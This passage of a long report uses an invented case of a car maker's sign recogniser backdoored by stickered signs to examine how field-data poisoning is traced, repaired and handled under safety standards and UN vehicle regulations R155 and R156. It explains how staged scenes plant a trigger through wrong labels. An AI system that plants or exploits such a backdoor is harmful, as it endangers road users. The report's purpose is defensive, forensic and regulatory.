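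In nearly all these tests, researchers planted the poison themselves, so they knew which samples were poisoned. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which compares attribution methods on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, points out that real training data come with no such record.

### Searching the stored releases

The date of the crash doesn't show when the backdoor arose, because it may have been dormant for years. An investigator can narrow this down by testing stored releases. Suppose the attacker had waited, so that by the time of the crash the maker had 16 releases in storage and the July release was number 11. From the recording, the investigator prepares 100 pictures of speed limit signs showing 30 with yellow stickers on them, and the same pictures without the stickers. A release fails if it reads most of the stickered signs as 80 but reads the clean ones correctly.

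The investigator already knows that release 16 fails, and looks for the first that does:

1. Release 8 passes, so the first bad release is between 9 and 16.
2. Release 12 fails, so it is between 9 and 12.
3. Release 10 passes, so it is 11 or 12.
4. Release 11 fails, so it is 11.

Each test halves the number of candidate versions, so four tests are enough to search 16. The more versions there are, the more tests this avoids. A product that changes every five hours goes through about 440 versions in three months, and nine tests would be enough to search them.

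The search works only if the behaviour persists once the model has learned it. If each release is trained only on the last year's clips, a backdoor can fade and come back. Suppose releases 3 to 6 also fail. The same four tests would lead to release 11, and the investigator would miss the earlier attack. A sign recogniser can process a few hundred pictures in minutes, so the car maker should test all 16 releases. Halving is worthwhile when each test is slow or there are thousands of versions.

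When poisoned samples accumulate gradually, a search for the first bad release leads to only one of the many batches responsible. Suppose an attacker gets the same number of hostile clips into every batch, and the share of stickered signs that the recogniser misreads rises by 6 percentage points per release, from 6% in release 1 to 96% in release 16. With the limit at 50%, release 8 passes at 48%, and the search ends at release 9, with 54%. But the ninth batch contains only one sixteenth of the hostile clips, so removing it alone would leave the rest. Plotting the error rate for all the releases would reveal the steady rise. With an online learner, the steps can be so small that no version is meaningfully the first bad one.

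The search also requires a known trigger. If the crashed car had saved no picture of the sign, the investigator would have only ordinary signs to test with, and all 16 releases would pass. They could guess at triggers, such as rain, graffiti or a certain kind of pole. Each guess would take only four tests, but the possible triggers are endless. Software that reconstructs triggers from a model helps in some cases. When Shan and colleagues tried one such program, Neural Cleanse, it recovered simple patches but found no trigger in the face recogniser whose trigger was eyeglasses. The maker's best precaution is to have its cars save the images the recogniser received in the seconds before a crash.

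### From release to batch to channel

Once the investigator knows that release 11 is the first bad one, they can use the lineage records to find what changed since release 10. The changes may include new clips, new labels on old clips, and a new version of the labelling program. If they affect a million clips, the investigator can apply the forensic methods to those clips instead of the whole training set, or list the ones whose labels disagree with what the car read at the time.

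The records of the 500 suspect samples show that all were uploaded in April, through the rule that uploads signs read with low confidence. They also show that every wrong label came from one version of the labelling program, and that the clips come from only three places. The small number of places is the best sign of a staged attack, since a single stickered sign could be a prank. The upload dates give only the latest date the attacker could have acted. To learn that the stickers went up in March, the investigator would need outside evidence, such as a road crew's report.

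The carmaker's records can show which cars filmed the signs, unless it has deleted the link between the footage and the car, as BMW does. But the cars belong to commuters, and the company has no record of the person who put the stickers on the signs. A chatbot company can trace an attacker more easily because hostile ratings come from the attacker's accounts, though the attacker may have stolen those accounts or opened them under false names.

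In federated learning, the investigator has to start from the supplier, because the operator sees the devices' updates but not the samples. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present a method for this in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that the operator stored the updates during training.

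Tracing depends on records that nobody has falsified. An attacker with access to the lineage database could shift the blame to another channel or supplier. Shan and colleagues call protecting such records an open problem, and recommend that a person confirm the result before the company acts against anyone.

### What to keep, and for how long

The car maker needs the weights of every release, the list of samples used to train it, the labels with the name and version of whatever assigned them, and the clips themselves. Storage is affordable. For a million clips a quarter, the lineage records need 1 GB at 1 kB per clip. The clips need 5 TB a quarter at 5 MB each, or 200 TB over ten years. Gao and colleagues note that companies rarely keep the gradients from training, but an investigator can compute new ones from the stored model and data. Some attribution methods also add up a sample's effect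 over checkpoints saved during training, so they require the company to have kept those checkpoints.

A backdoor can stay dormant as long as a release is in use, so the maker should keep the evidence at least until it has retired every release trained on the clips, directly or through an earlier release. For cars, this can mean 15 years or more. The maker may need to keep the evidence longer if a court can order it to disclose that evidence.

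Data protection law, however, may require the maker to delete clips needed for tracing. The clips show faces, number plates and where customers drive, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased. Deleting a hostile clip after training destroys the evidence without removing the backdoor. An attacker who filmed the signs with a private car could even request the deletion. The regulation has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but the maker may struggle to justify keeping every clip on that ground before there is any dispute.

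A compromise is to delete the clip but keep a short record of its date, approximate location, channel, label and the releases trained on it. The investigator could still see that many clips of three signs had arrived in one month, or that one source had asked for 200 clips to be deleted. However, the investigator could no longer check the clip for a sticker, and the record may itself count as personal data if someone can link it to a customer.

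Duties to delete data may also extend to models trained on it. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites legal scholars who argue that the law could treat a model as personal data. The paper also describes an attack in which users submit samples chosen to make their later removal from the model as slow as possible.

### Repairing the model

To repair a release trained on the 500 clips, the maker can retrain without them or try machine unlearning, which means removing their effect from the existing model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that unlearning ideally produces the same model as retraining from scratch, but faster.

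Retraining is the safer choice if the investigator has found all the poison. Otherwise, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, the remaining samples can teach the new model the same trigger. The lowest recall in the tests by Shan and colleagues was 96.8%. At that rate, the investigator would miss 16 of the 500 clips, which may be too few to matter. In the eyeglasses test, removing the samples the method had missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for a random set of the same size, so the missed samples were mostly harmless. But it is still unknown how few clips would be enough to teach the trigger.

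Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for cases where only part of the poison is known. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *MUBox* (2025) compared several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and found that, even with all the poisoned samples known, their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method no longer preserved the model's accuracy when the number of samples to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Unlearning may be useful in an emergency, but a maker should not rely on it alone in a product that can kill people.

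The car maker can feasibly retrain because it already trains a new recogniser every quarter, and it can return the fleet to release 10 in the meantime. It should correct the 500 labels rather than delete the clips, which are useful training data once correctly labelled. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far more, but if the poison came in through user ratings, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint before those ratings and repeat only the tuning.

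The investigator also has to find every other model that learned from the clips. If the labelling program is one of them, the maker must repair it before using it to label data for the next recogniser.

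## Which lifecycle phase owns the hazard

The car maker can trace the October crash to the clips that caused it, but that does not settle who should have stopped them. Engineers in safety-critical industries try to settle this in advance by dividing a product's life into phases, from the first concept to scrapping, and making someone responsible for controlling each known hazard in a particular phase.

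### How a hazard gets a phase and an owner

Much of this practice comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Engineers look for hazards before they design anything. They turn each hazard into a safety requirement, assign it to a part of the system, and later show that the part meets it. Their organisation names the people responsible for each phase. iTeh Standards' *IEC 61508-3:2010* summarises the software part of the standard, in which the phases run from safety requirements through design and integration to operation and modification.

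The important phase for retraining is modification. It starts with an authorised request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. Someone then analyses the likely impact. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, guidance from a maker of industrial control systems, recommends that a competent person or team write this analysis and that someone independent approve it. If the change could affect safety, the work returns to the first phase affected and continues from there. For example, running a tank at higher pressure would mean going back to the hazard analysis, because the tank may burst in situations nobody considered before.

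The rule dates back to at least IEC (1998), which had a clause on software modification at a time when software normally changed only because a programmer rewrote it.

### What would start a fresh analysis

In the road-sign case, the obvious starting point under IEC 61508 is the request in May to replace the recogniser. The engineers must then decide which phase the change affects first. Only the data are new, while the requirements for reading signs, the network design and the training program are unchanged. An engineer could reasonably repeat the training step and test the result, as the maker did. Poor performance in service can also lead to a request, but no car performed poorly until October. The 2010 edition recommends a security analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, so a team that had thought of tampered signs during the hazard analysis would have had a reason to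 go further.

ISO 26262, the adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, has a similar rule. A change request gives the reason for a change and describes it exactly, and authorised people decide on the request after an impact analysis. The rule applies to work products, which are the documents and other results the standard requires. A maker that puts its training set under this control would have to analyse the impact of adding a million clips, but one that controls only the collection procedure might not, because the procedure is the same every quarter.

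ISO 26262 also requires manufacturers to monitor for safety incidents in the field. The March readings were not incidents, because every car read the stickered signs correctly. Even if a car had misread one, the manufacturer's engineers might have passed the case to colleagues who work with ISO 21448, because no part had malfunctioned.

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, works differently. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a maker of driver assistance would have to adopt it voluntarily. The maker writes a safety case of claims and evidence, and attaches measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims. If a measurement goes beyond its limit, the claim may be false and the maker has to review it, even if no one has proposed a change.

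One claim in the road-sign case could be that the training labels are accurate. A suitable indicator would be the share of clips whose label differs from the car's own reading. In the earlier example, that share was 2%, or 20,000 clips in a million. Without the 500 hostile clips, it would have been about 1.95%, a difference too small to trigger any sensible alarm. But if the maker had calculated the indicator for each sign in April, before the training run, it would have found three signs where every label contradicted the car. UL 4600 therefore allows an early warning, but only if someone has chosen an indicator local enough to show the problem.

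AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more specific about data. It guides engineers through six stages in building a safety case for a machine-learning component:

1. define the scope of the safety case
2. derive safety requirements for the component
3. collect and check the data
4. train the model
5. verify it
6. integrate it into the larger system

In the data stage, the engineers write requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then check each dataset against them and rework any that fail. For the car maker, the accuracy requirement would apply when it assembled the training set in May, and a thorough label check would have found the wrong labels that the maker's spot check missed. A few stickered signs could even seem to improve the dataset's relevance, completeness or balance, and none of the four requirements covers whether someone staged the scene.

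Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Implementing requirements using ML*, also guidance from York, use a simpler lifecycle of four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The first three produce the model. When a maker trains on field data, the data collected during deployment, including the hostile clips, enters data management for the next release.

| Framework | What starts a fresh analysis | Earliest date in the road-sign case |
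|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | An authorised request for a modification | May, with the request for a new recogniser |
| ISO 26262 | A change request or a safety incident in the field | May, with the change request |
| UL 4600 | An indicator that goes beyond its limit | April, with an indicator for each sign; otherwise October |
| AMLAS | A dataset or model that fails a requirement | May, if the label check is thorough |

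### The clips are older than the change request

Engineers normally analyse a change when someone proposes it, by comparing the product before and after. The change that mattered here took place on three roads in March, without a change request. By the time someone at the car maker wrote the May request, the stickered clips had been in storage for weeks. They had arrived under a procedure that the maker had approved long before and had not altered since. Anyone asked what was different about the May release could truthfully have answered "more data", as in the previous quarter.

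One solution is to treat each batch as a change that requires its own analysis. A car maker that retrains quarterly would need only four analyses a year. Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, would need more than 400 in three months, too many for any team to do carefully. Even four a year could become a formality if the first dozen find nothing.

The maker could instead analyse the intake procedure once, assuming that some incoming clips are hostile, and use indicators to decide which batches need a closer look. This combines the hazard analysis of IEC 61508 with the indicators of UL 4600. It takes less work than fully analysing every batch, but it relies on the indicators, so the maker should still have people examine an occasional batch that raised no alarm.

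### One hazard in three log entries

Safety teams keep a hazard log, a list of every known hazard with its causes, its controls, the person responsible and the evidence that the controls work. In the invented case, the hazard is that a car drives past a 30 km/h sign at 80 km/h. The log entry will differ greatly depending on which lifecycle phase the team assigns the cause to.

| | Development hazard | Operational hazard | Hazard of the data interface |
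|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wrong labels teach the recogniser to read 30 as 80 | Someone alters a sign and a car in service misreads it | Clips of altered signs enter the training set with wrong labels |
| Control | A second round of labelling; tests with altered signs | Comparison with a map; return to an earlier release | Quarantine; a limit on clips per sign; comparison of each label with the car's reading |
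| Owner | The manager of the July release | The head of fleet safety | A named person who can hold back a batch |
| Evidence | Label audit and test report | Incident reports and logs from the cars | Lineage records, a list of rejected clips, and trials with staged signs |
| When the team closes the entry | At the release decision | When the maker retires the release | When the maker stops training on uploads |

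The development entry would probably lead to better tests, but its owner is responsible for only one release. The manager of the July release may have had no staff looking at incoming clips in April, and moves on to other work after July. The owner of the operational entry would have seen no incident in March, so would have had little reason to warn the training team. But the operational controls are still necessary, because a comparison with a map works regardless of how the recogniser learned its mistake.

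The data-interface entry covers the weeks between upload and training, when neither of the other owners is monitoring the data. This entry follows from treating the training pipeline as a system in operation. Its owner needs the authority to delay a release that other people are waiting for, because the role is of little use without it.

Under ISO 26262, a car maker and a supplier that develop a part together write a development interface agreement, which lists who does which safety task and who hands over what. The maker could write a similar agreement between its own departments, with the fleet team as the supplier of clips. The fleet team would have to deliver each clip with its location and the car's reading, and the training team would refuse clips without them.

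If one hazard has three entries, three people may each assume that someone else is dealing with it. It is safer to record a single hazard with three causes and make one person accountable for all of it.

### The retraining loop as a control loop

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that doesn't require engineers to pick a phase at all. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a problem of control. The analyst draws the controllers, the actions available to them, the process they control and the feedback they receive. For the car maker, the drawing could look like this:

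```
                 Training team
        (believes the labels are correct)
           |                        ^
           | admits clips,          | labelled clips,
           | approves release       | test scores
           v                        |
   Training run and           Upload rule and
   wireless update            labelling program
           |                        ^
           v                        |
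             Cars reading road signs
                        ^
                        |
               Attacker's stickers
```

For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. The answers are called unsafe control actions. The important one here is: *the training team admits clips to the training set while their labels are wrong.*

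The analyst then asks why a sensible team would do this. The team believed the labels were correct because a spot check had found no problem. Its other feedback had passed through the labelling program, which the stickers had fooled, and the test labels may have come from the same program. The analyst can therefore derive a rule that the team must not admit clips of a sign until a source other than the labelling program, such as the car's own reading or a human labeller, confirms the label.

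An analyst can reach this rule without considering an attacker, because labels can also be wrong by accident. That is a considerable advantage over methods that start from a list of attacks. But the rule has no effect on a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct. The unsafe action would then be to admit staged clips, and the team has no way to identify them from the loop.

The loop also differs from most feedback loops that engineers draw. If a heating system's sensor gives false readings, the room gets too hot or too cold, but the system recovers once someone replaces the sensor. In retraining, the feedback also becomes training data for the next release. If the team trained the July release on false labels, correcting the labelling program does not remove the fault from any car that has that release.

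### Freezing the model in service

Some regulators avoid part of this difficulty by not allowing a model to learn in service. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper of March 2024 covers only models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. EASA also says it will initially not accept machine learning in items at the two strictest assurance levels for aircraft parts, A and B.

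EASA has since moved closer to binding rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and more highly automated systems. It was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The agency has not changed its position on learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA as saying that the November proposal does not permit continuous or online learning in certified environments. Developers are to retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled and documented change.

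The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will begin with learned AI, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Both agencies are waiting for an industry standard that the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE once expected to publish it by the end of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D. A separate EUROCAE report on information security for AI-based systems is also still a draft.

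Freezing a model lets engineers test the same version that will fly and stops an attacker from altering it from one hour to the next. But the recogniser in the invented case was frozen too. The hostile clips had shaped its weights during training in May, and a rule about what happens in service does not apply to training.

The same could happen in aviation. Suppose a company sells a camera system that finds the runway, and retrains it every winter on recordings from airlines. Someone who altered the markings at a small airfield in summer could influence the next version, even though every model in service had been frozen since its approval.

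Aviation guards against this through its rules on data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance has applicants verify the quality of their datasets, including the labels, and document how they produced each model version, starting with the raw data. These steps would make wrong labels easier to find and a poisoned model much easier to trace. However, a well-documented recording of a staged scene would still pass if its label looked right.

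Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned that the new standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. Expected error is a poor guide to a backdoor because a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes it. Testing small changes could find the backdoor in the road-sign case if one of the changes was a yellow sticker. Testers could get the idea to try a sticker from records of where the data came from, so an authority needs evidence about both the development process and the finished model.

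The evidence may come from different departments. In its suggested questions for aviation authorities, EASA puts the one about how applicants protected their datasets under "AI assurance" and the one about detecting cyber threats and misuse after deployment under "operational monitoring". Recordings from aircraft in service belong under both headings, so an authority could receive satisfactory answers to both questions and still not know who checks the recordings as they move from operation to development.

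The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more permissive. It does not cover ordinary cars, but it would cover a driverless forklift that uses a camera to stop for people, and it allows such a machine to keep learning under certain conditions. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is likely to evolve after sale. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

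The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A forklift that adjusts its model's weights as it drives clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a forklift whose model is frozen between quarterly updates, each trained on recordings from the manufacturer's whole fleet. If the term does not cover it, the manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment required for self-evolving systems by freezing the model between updates, even though the forklifts would remain just as open to field-data poisoning.

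In either case, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Researchers have published backdoors triggered by sticky notes and traffic cones, so a manufacturer that trains on recordings from its customers' warehouses would struggle to argue that such a backdoor was unforeseeable.

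## Vehicle rules on cybersecurity and software updates

Ordinary cars fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but in Europe, Japan and many other countries they need type approval. An authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and the maker must then build every car to match. Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29. Its regulations R155, on cybersecurity, and R156, on software updates, apply to the car maker in the invented case. Both have been in force since January 2021.

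### A certificate for the maker, an approval for the car

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a maker to first get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures and responsibilities by which it handles cyber risks to its vehicles. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. The maker then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and must include an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the maker failed to consider the threats in the regulation's Annex 5.

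The management system must cover three phases, which R155 defines by the vehicle type rather than by the software. Development is the period before type approval. Production lasts as long as the maker builds the type, and post-production then lasts until the last such car is off the road. In the invented case, the maker is already selling the cars when it trains the July release in May, so the training run belongs to the production phase, although the engineers would call it development.

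The regulation still covers training, because the management system must cover all three phases. But the authority based its approval on tests from before the car went on sale, when the July recogniser did not exist, so it depends on the maker's continuing duties. The maker must keep its risk assessment current, monitor registered cars for attacks, and report the results at least once a year. It must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the documents behind the approval or the type's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. The July release runs on the same electronics with the same connections and code as its predecessor, so the maker would probably see nothing to notify.

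### Does R155 reach the training servers and the clips?

Annex 5 covers attacks through back-end servers, the maker's computers that exchange data with its cars, and separately lists protective measures for areas outside the vehicle. It clearly applies to a server that collects clips and sends out new releases, and less clearly to a training cluster that only receives files from another server. But a maker could hardly justify leaving its training servers out, because the risk assessment must also consider interactions with external systems, and the management system must cover contracted service providers, such as an outside labelling company.

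The clips are harder to classify under Annex 5 because it does not mention training data, and the amendments up to January 2025 did not add it. One amendment improved the examples of spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. But those examples concern false radio messages from other vehicles and false satellite navigation signals, whereas a sign with a sticker on it transmits no signal.

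Several entries come close:

| Entry in Annex 5 | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 Unauthorised internet access to data on a server | An intruder could add clips or change labels | The person with the stickers never connects to the server |
| 6.1 Accepting information from an untrusted source | Anyone can alter a scene on a public road | The entry concerns messages to the car, and the remedy is to verify their authenticity and integrity |
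| 12.3 Manipulation of software before an intact update process | The July release is corrupt before delivery starts | The remedy is a secure update procedure |
| 20.4 Falsification of driving data | The maker receives misleading data from its cars | The clips are genuine recordings |
| 27.1 Software engineered to enable an attack | The backdoor enables the October attack | The entry concerns parts and supplies |
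| 32.1 Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | The sticker changes what the camera sees | The example is a magnet on a gearbox sensor, and the remedy is to prevent unauthorised access |

Entry 12.3 best describes the result in July, and entry 32.1 best describes the method in March. A magnet beside a gearbox sensor and a sticker in front of a camera both leave the sensor intact and make it record something misleading, but the magnet affects only its own car, while the sticker affects a later release for the whole fleet. The most useful remedy in the annex, listed under entry 20.4, is to compare data from different sources. For the car maker, that would mean comparing each label with the car's own reading or with a map.

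The annex also lists "Software altered but no operational effects" among the possible impacts of an attack. That description fits the dormant backdoor between July and October.

These entries are a minimum, since the assessment must also consider "any other relevant risk". Given the published sticky-note attack on stop signs, a maker that retrains on road footage would struggle to argue that poisoning is irrelevant. On the better reading, R155 covers field-data poisoning. It defines cybersecurity as the protection of electrical or electronic components from cyber threats, and a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. A maker could object that a sticker on a sign is not an electrical or electronic component, but the component at risk is the one that runs the recogniser. In practice, much depends on whether the maker thinks of poisoning, because an official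 could find a good answer to every entry in Annex 5 and never ask about the road footage.

### Does a retrained recogniser need a new approval?

R156 similarly requires a certificate for the maker's software update management system and an approval for the vehicle type. The certificate is also valid for at most three years, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021). R156 defines software to include data as well as instructions, so new weights count as an update even if the maker has not changed the code.

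For every update, the maker must assess the effect on type approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) has it consider whether:

- entries in the information package, the documents submitted for approval, will need to change
- earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle after the modification
- any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval.

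The July release has the same camera, network design and purpose as the one before, so the documents and the functions probably stay the same. It is harder to say whether the earlier test results still apply. An engineer who changes the radio software can show that the braking code is untouched, so the brake tests still count. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a network, and so its answer to any image. On a strict reading, no earlier test of sign reading covers the July release. The maker would reply that it repeated the tests and the new release did better, so the approved performance is unchanged.

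The wording allows both readings, but the maker's reading is more workable because under the strict one, every quarterly release would have to go back to the authority. A retrained network with unchanged code and purpose therefore always needs an assessment under R156, but does not automatically need an extension of the approval. If the recogniser does not contribute to any system that needs approval, there is no approval to extend.

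This decision also affects what an inspector can see in the car. R156 uses identification numbers called RXSWINs, in which X stands for the regulation that applies to the system. UL Solutions' *Software update management systems according UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation 79. In the original version of R156, the maker has to change the number only if new software leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that the July release needs neither, a car with the backdoor and a car without it can show the same number. An investigator would then need the maker's register of software versions to tell them apart. If a maker chooses not to store RXSWINs in its cars, the cars must show the software version itself, and the maker must declare each new version to the authority.

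A newer version of R156, the "01 series of amendments", revises the rules for these numbers, and experts are still discussing what it requires. According to one paper on GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. The same paper proposes deleting the duty to declare every new version. This would reduce paperwork but remove one of the few signals an authority gets when a maker replaces a model without applying for an extension.

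### A complete record with nothing about the data

R156 also requires a record of each update. The car maker could fill it in for the July release without making a false statement:

| Entry in the record | The maker's honest answer in July |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the update | Better reading of speed-limit signs |
| Systems or functions it may affect | Sign recogniser and speed control |
| Which of these have type approval | Speed control |
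| Whether it affects the requirements for them | No, according to repeated tests |
| Whether it affects any approval parameter | No |
| Whether the maker sought approval for it | No |
| How and under what conditions it may run | While the car is parked, with the owner's agreement |
| Confirmation that it will run safely and securely | Yes, with a signed file |
| Confirmation that it passed verification and validation | Yes, with better results than the previous release |

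None of the entries covers where the training data came from. The last one could include the subject indirectly, because a maker could add label checks and tests with altered signs to its validation. An authority could also ask for the dataset version, the intake channels and the results of the ingestion gate. This would add little work, since a maker with lineage records already has the information.

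### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Much of R156 deals with getting an update into the car safely. UL Solutions names the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the update as the most important goals. Makers usually protect integrity with a digital signature:

1. The maker puts the finished file *M* through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, *H*(*M*). Finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
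2. The maker uses a secret key to produce a signature, *s*, for that fingerprint.
3. The car receives a file *M*′ together with *s*. It computes *H*(*M*′) and uses the maker's public key to check whether *s* belongs to that fingerprint.
4. The car installs the file only if the check succeeds.

A successful check shows that *M*′ is the file the maker signed. In the invented case, the hostile clips changed the weights in May, before the maker computed the fingerprint. The backdoor was already part of *M*, so every car verifies the signature correctly and installs an exact copy of the backdoor.

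The remedy for entry 12.3 in R155 therefore does not help here. The entry describes software that is corrupted before an intact update process begins, but the remedy is to secure the update process. Signing the list of training clips as well would make tracing easier but would not expose the staged scenes.

Protection against tampering can also complicate the repair. UL Solutions explains that cars must be able to return to their previous software if an update fails or is interrupted, but the July update installs perfectly, so it would not trigger this safeguard. R155 also requires makers to consider attacks that replay an old update to downgrade a car's software, so a well-protected car may block the June version. To restore the earlier recogniser across the fleet after the October crash, the maker might have to package the old weights as a new version, sign it and repeat the R156 assessment.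 It should prepare for this in advance, because drivers would remain at risk at the bend if the paperwork took three weeks.

### Would anyone log the sticker as an attack?

Both regulations leave much of the detail to industry standards. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, finds in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that R155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, and names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to R156. WP.29's guidance on R156 also refers to ISO 24089, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance is not mandatory.

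ISO 24089 covers how a company organises updates, builds an update package, checks that it suits the vehicles and distributes it. It gives much less guidance on how a model inside the package was trained to read signs.

ISO/SAE 21434 is more useful because its threat analysis starts with what needs protecting and then covers how an attacker could damage it. In the road-sign case, the asset could be the recogniser and the property to protect its integrity. The damage would be a car passing a 30 sign at 80. In the attack path, the attacker puts stickers on signs, cars upload the images, the labelling program labels them wrongly, and the recogniser is trained on those labels. One of the standard's methods rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. This attack looks easy because stickers are cheap and the road is always open, but the attacker has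 to find a pattern that fools a labelling program nobody outside the company can see, then wait months for the result. A team might reasonably rate the attack as moderately difficult but its consequences as very severe, since one success affects the whole fleet.

The standard mainly covers the vehicle and its components, though analysts may also consider outside systems such as servers. A team could therefore follow the standard conscientiously and still limit its analysis to the car, leaving out the labelling program.

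When monitoring under ISO/SAE 21434, staff collect and sort information that might concern security. Information becomes a cybersecurity event once they find that it is relevant to one of their products or components, even if there has been no break-in. If the security team receives a road crew's report that someone is putting stickers on signs to confuse cars, the team should log an event.

The maker's own data are less clear. R155 requires the ability to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, but in March the logs would contain only cases where cars read a few signs correctly with low confidence. Such clips normally go to the SOTIF engineers, who look for difficult scenes, not attackers. They would be right to treat one sticker as vandalism, but if three signs with the same yellow mark cause trouble in the same month, the clips should also go to the security team.

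If the SOTIF engineers don't pass on the clips, the stickers will also be missing from the maker's yearly report, and the authority may not hear of them until after the crash. The maker therefore needs a written rule for passing on such patterns. R155 also requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks, which gives the maker another reason to keep the evidence.

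### Open disputes among authorities and makers

Authorities differ in how they apply the regulations. R155 requires each authority to share its assessment methods with the others. Italy's transport ministry, for example, set out its methods in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022). The disputes that have reached WP.29's expert groups are mostly about responsibilities and paperwork, but some also affect poisoned models.

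The certificate for the management system can come from a different authority than the approval of the car. Germany reported such a case and proposed in March 2026 that a single authority should issue both, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK replied that this would have "huge consequences" for makers that work with several authorities. Germany has the stronger argument for a product that learns from field data. If one authority audits how the maker handles clips and another approves the car that learned from them, each may assume that the other has checked how the clips affect the car.

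Makers have also long complained that both type-approval law and the national laws on registered cars affect updates after sale. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, raised this problem and called for countries to harmonise their rules. The July release goes to new cars in the factory and to registered cars, so the same weights may come under two sets of rules. France has since proposed letting makers apply for approvals that distinguish between software in new cars and software in registered cars.

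It is also unsettled how far duties extend after production ends. In May 2026, WP.29's experts were asked for guidance on the legal basis for such duties, with R155 as one of the examples. Under R155, the management system covers a vehicle type until its last car is off the road. But a backdoor can stay dormant for 15 years, and by then it should be clear which authority can still order a repair.

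### The new regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted a regulation on self-driving cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It will probably be numbered 185. Reports differ on when it takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* put it about a month away, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) put it in late 2026 or early 2027. According to the official notice, which is more reliable, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The regulation is therefore not in force as of October 2026 and will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

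The rules for driverless cars would not apply to the invented car maker, whose system only assists a driver, but a maker of driverless cars could use the same kind of sign recogniser. Such a maker will need an audited safety management system for the whole life cycle, a safety case and continuous monitoring in service, according to UN News (2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafters rely on these more than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This could help against poisoning, because a fixed test would probably not contain the trigger, whereas an auditor reading the safety case can ask why anyone should trust the labels.

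The monitoring duties are less suited to the problem. Makers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In March every car read the stickered signs correctly, so there would be nothing to report before October. The reports are also meant to lead to improvements, and in April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording that clarifies the link between monitoring, analysis and system updates. If a maker follows this, scenes from public roads can reach a training set by one more route.

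On 2 October 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to the regulation that include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. A backdoor is such a failure, since every car with the release has it. A list of topics for later work includes "system updates and thresholds", under which WP.29 could decide how much a model may change before the authority has to review it again.

### China

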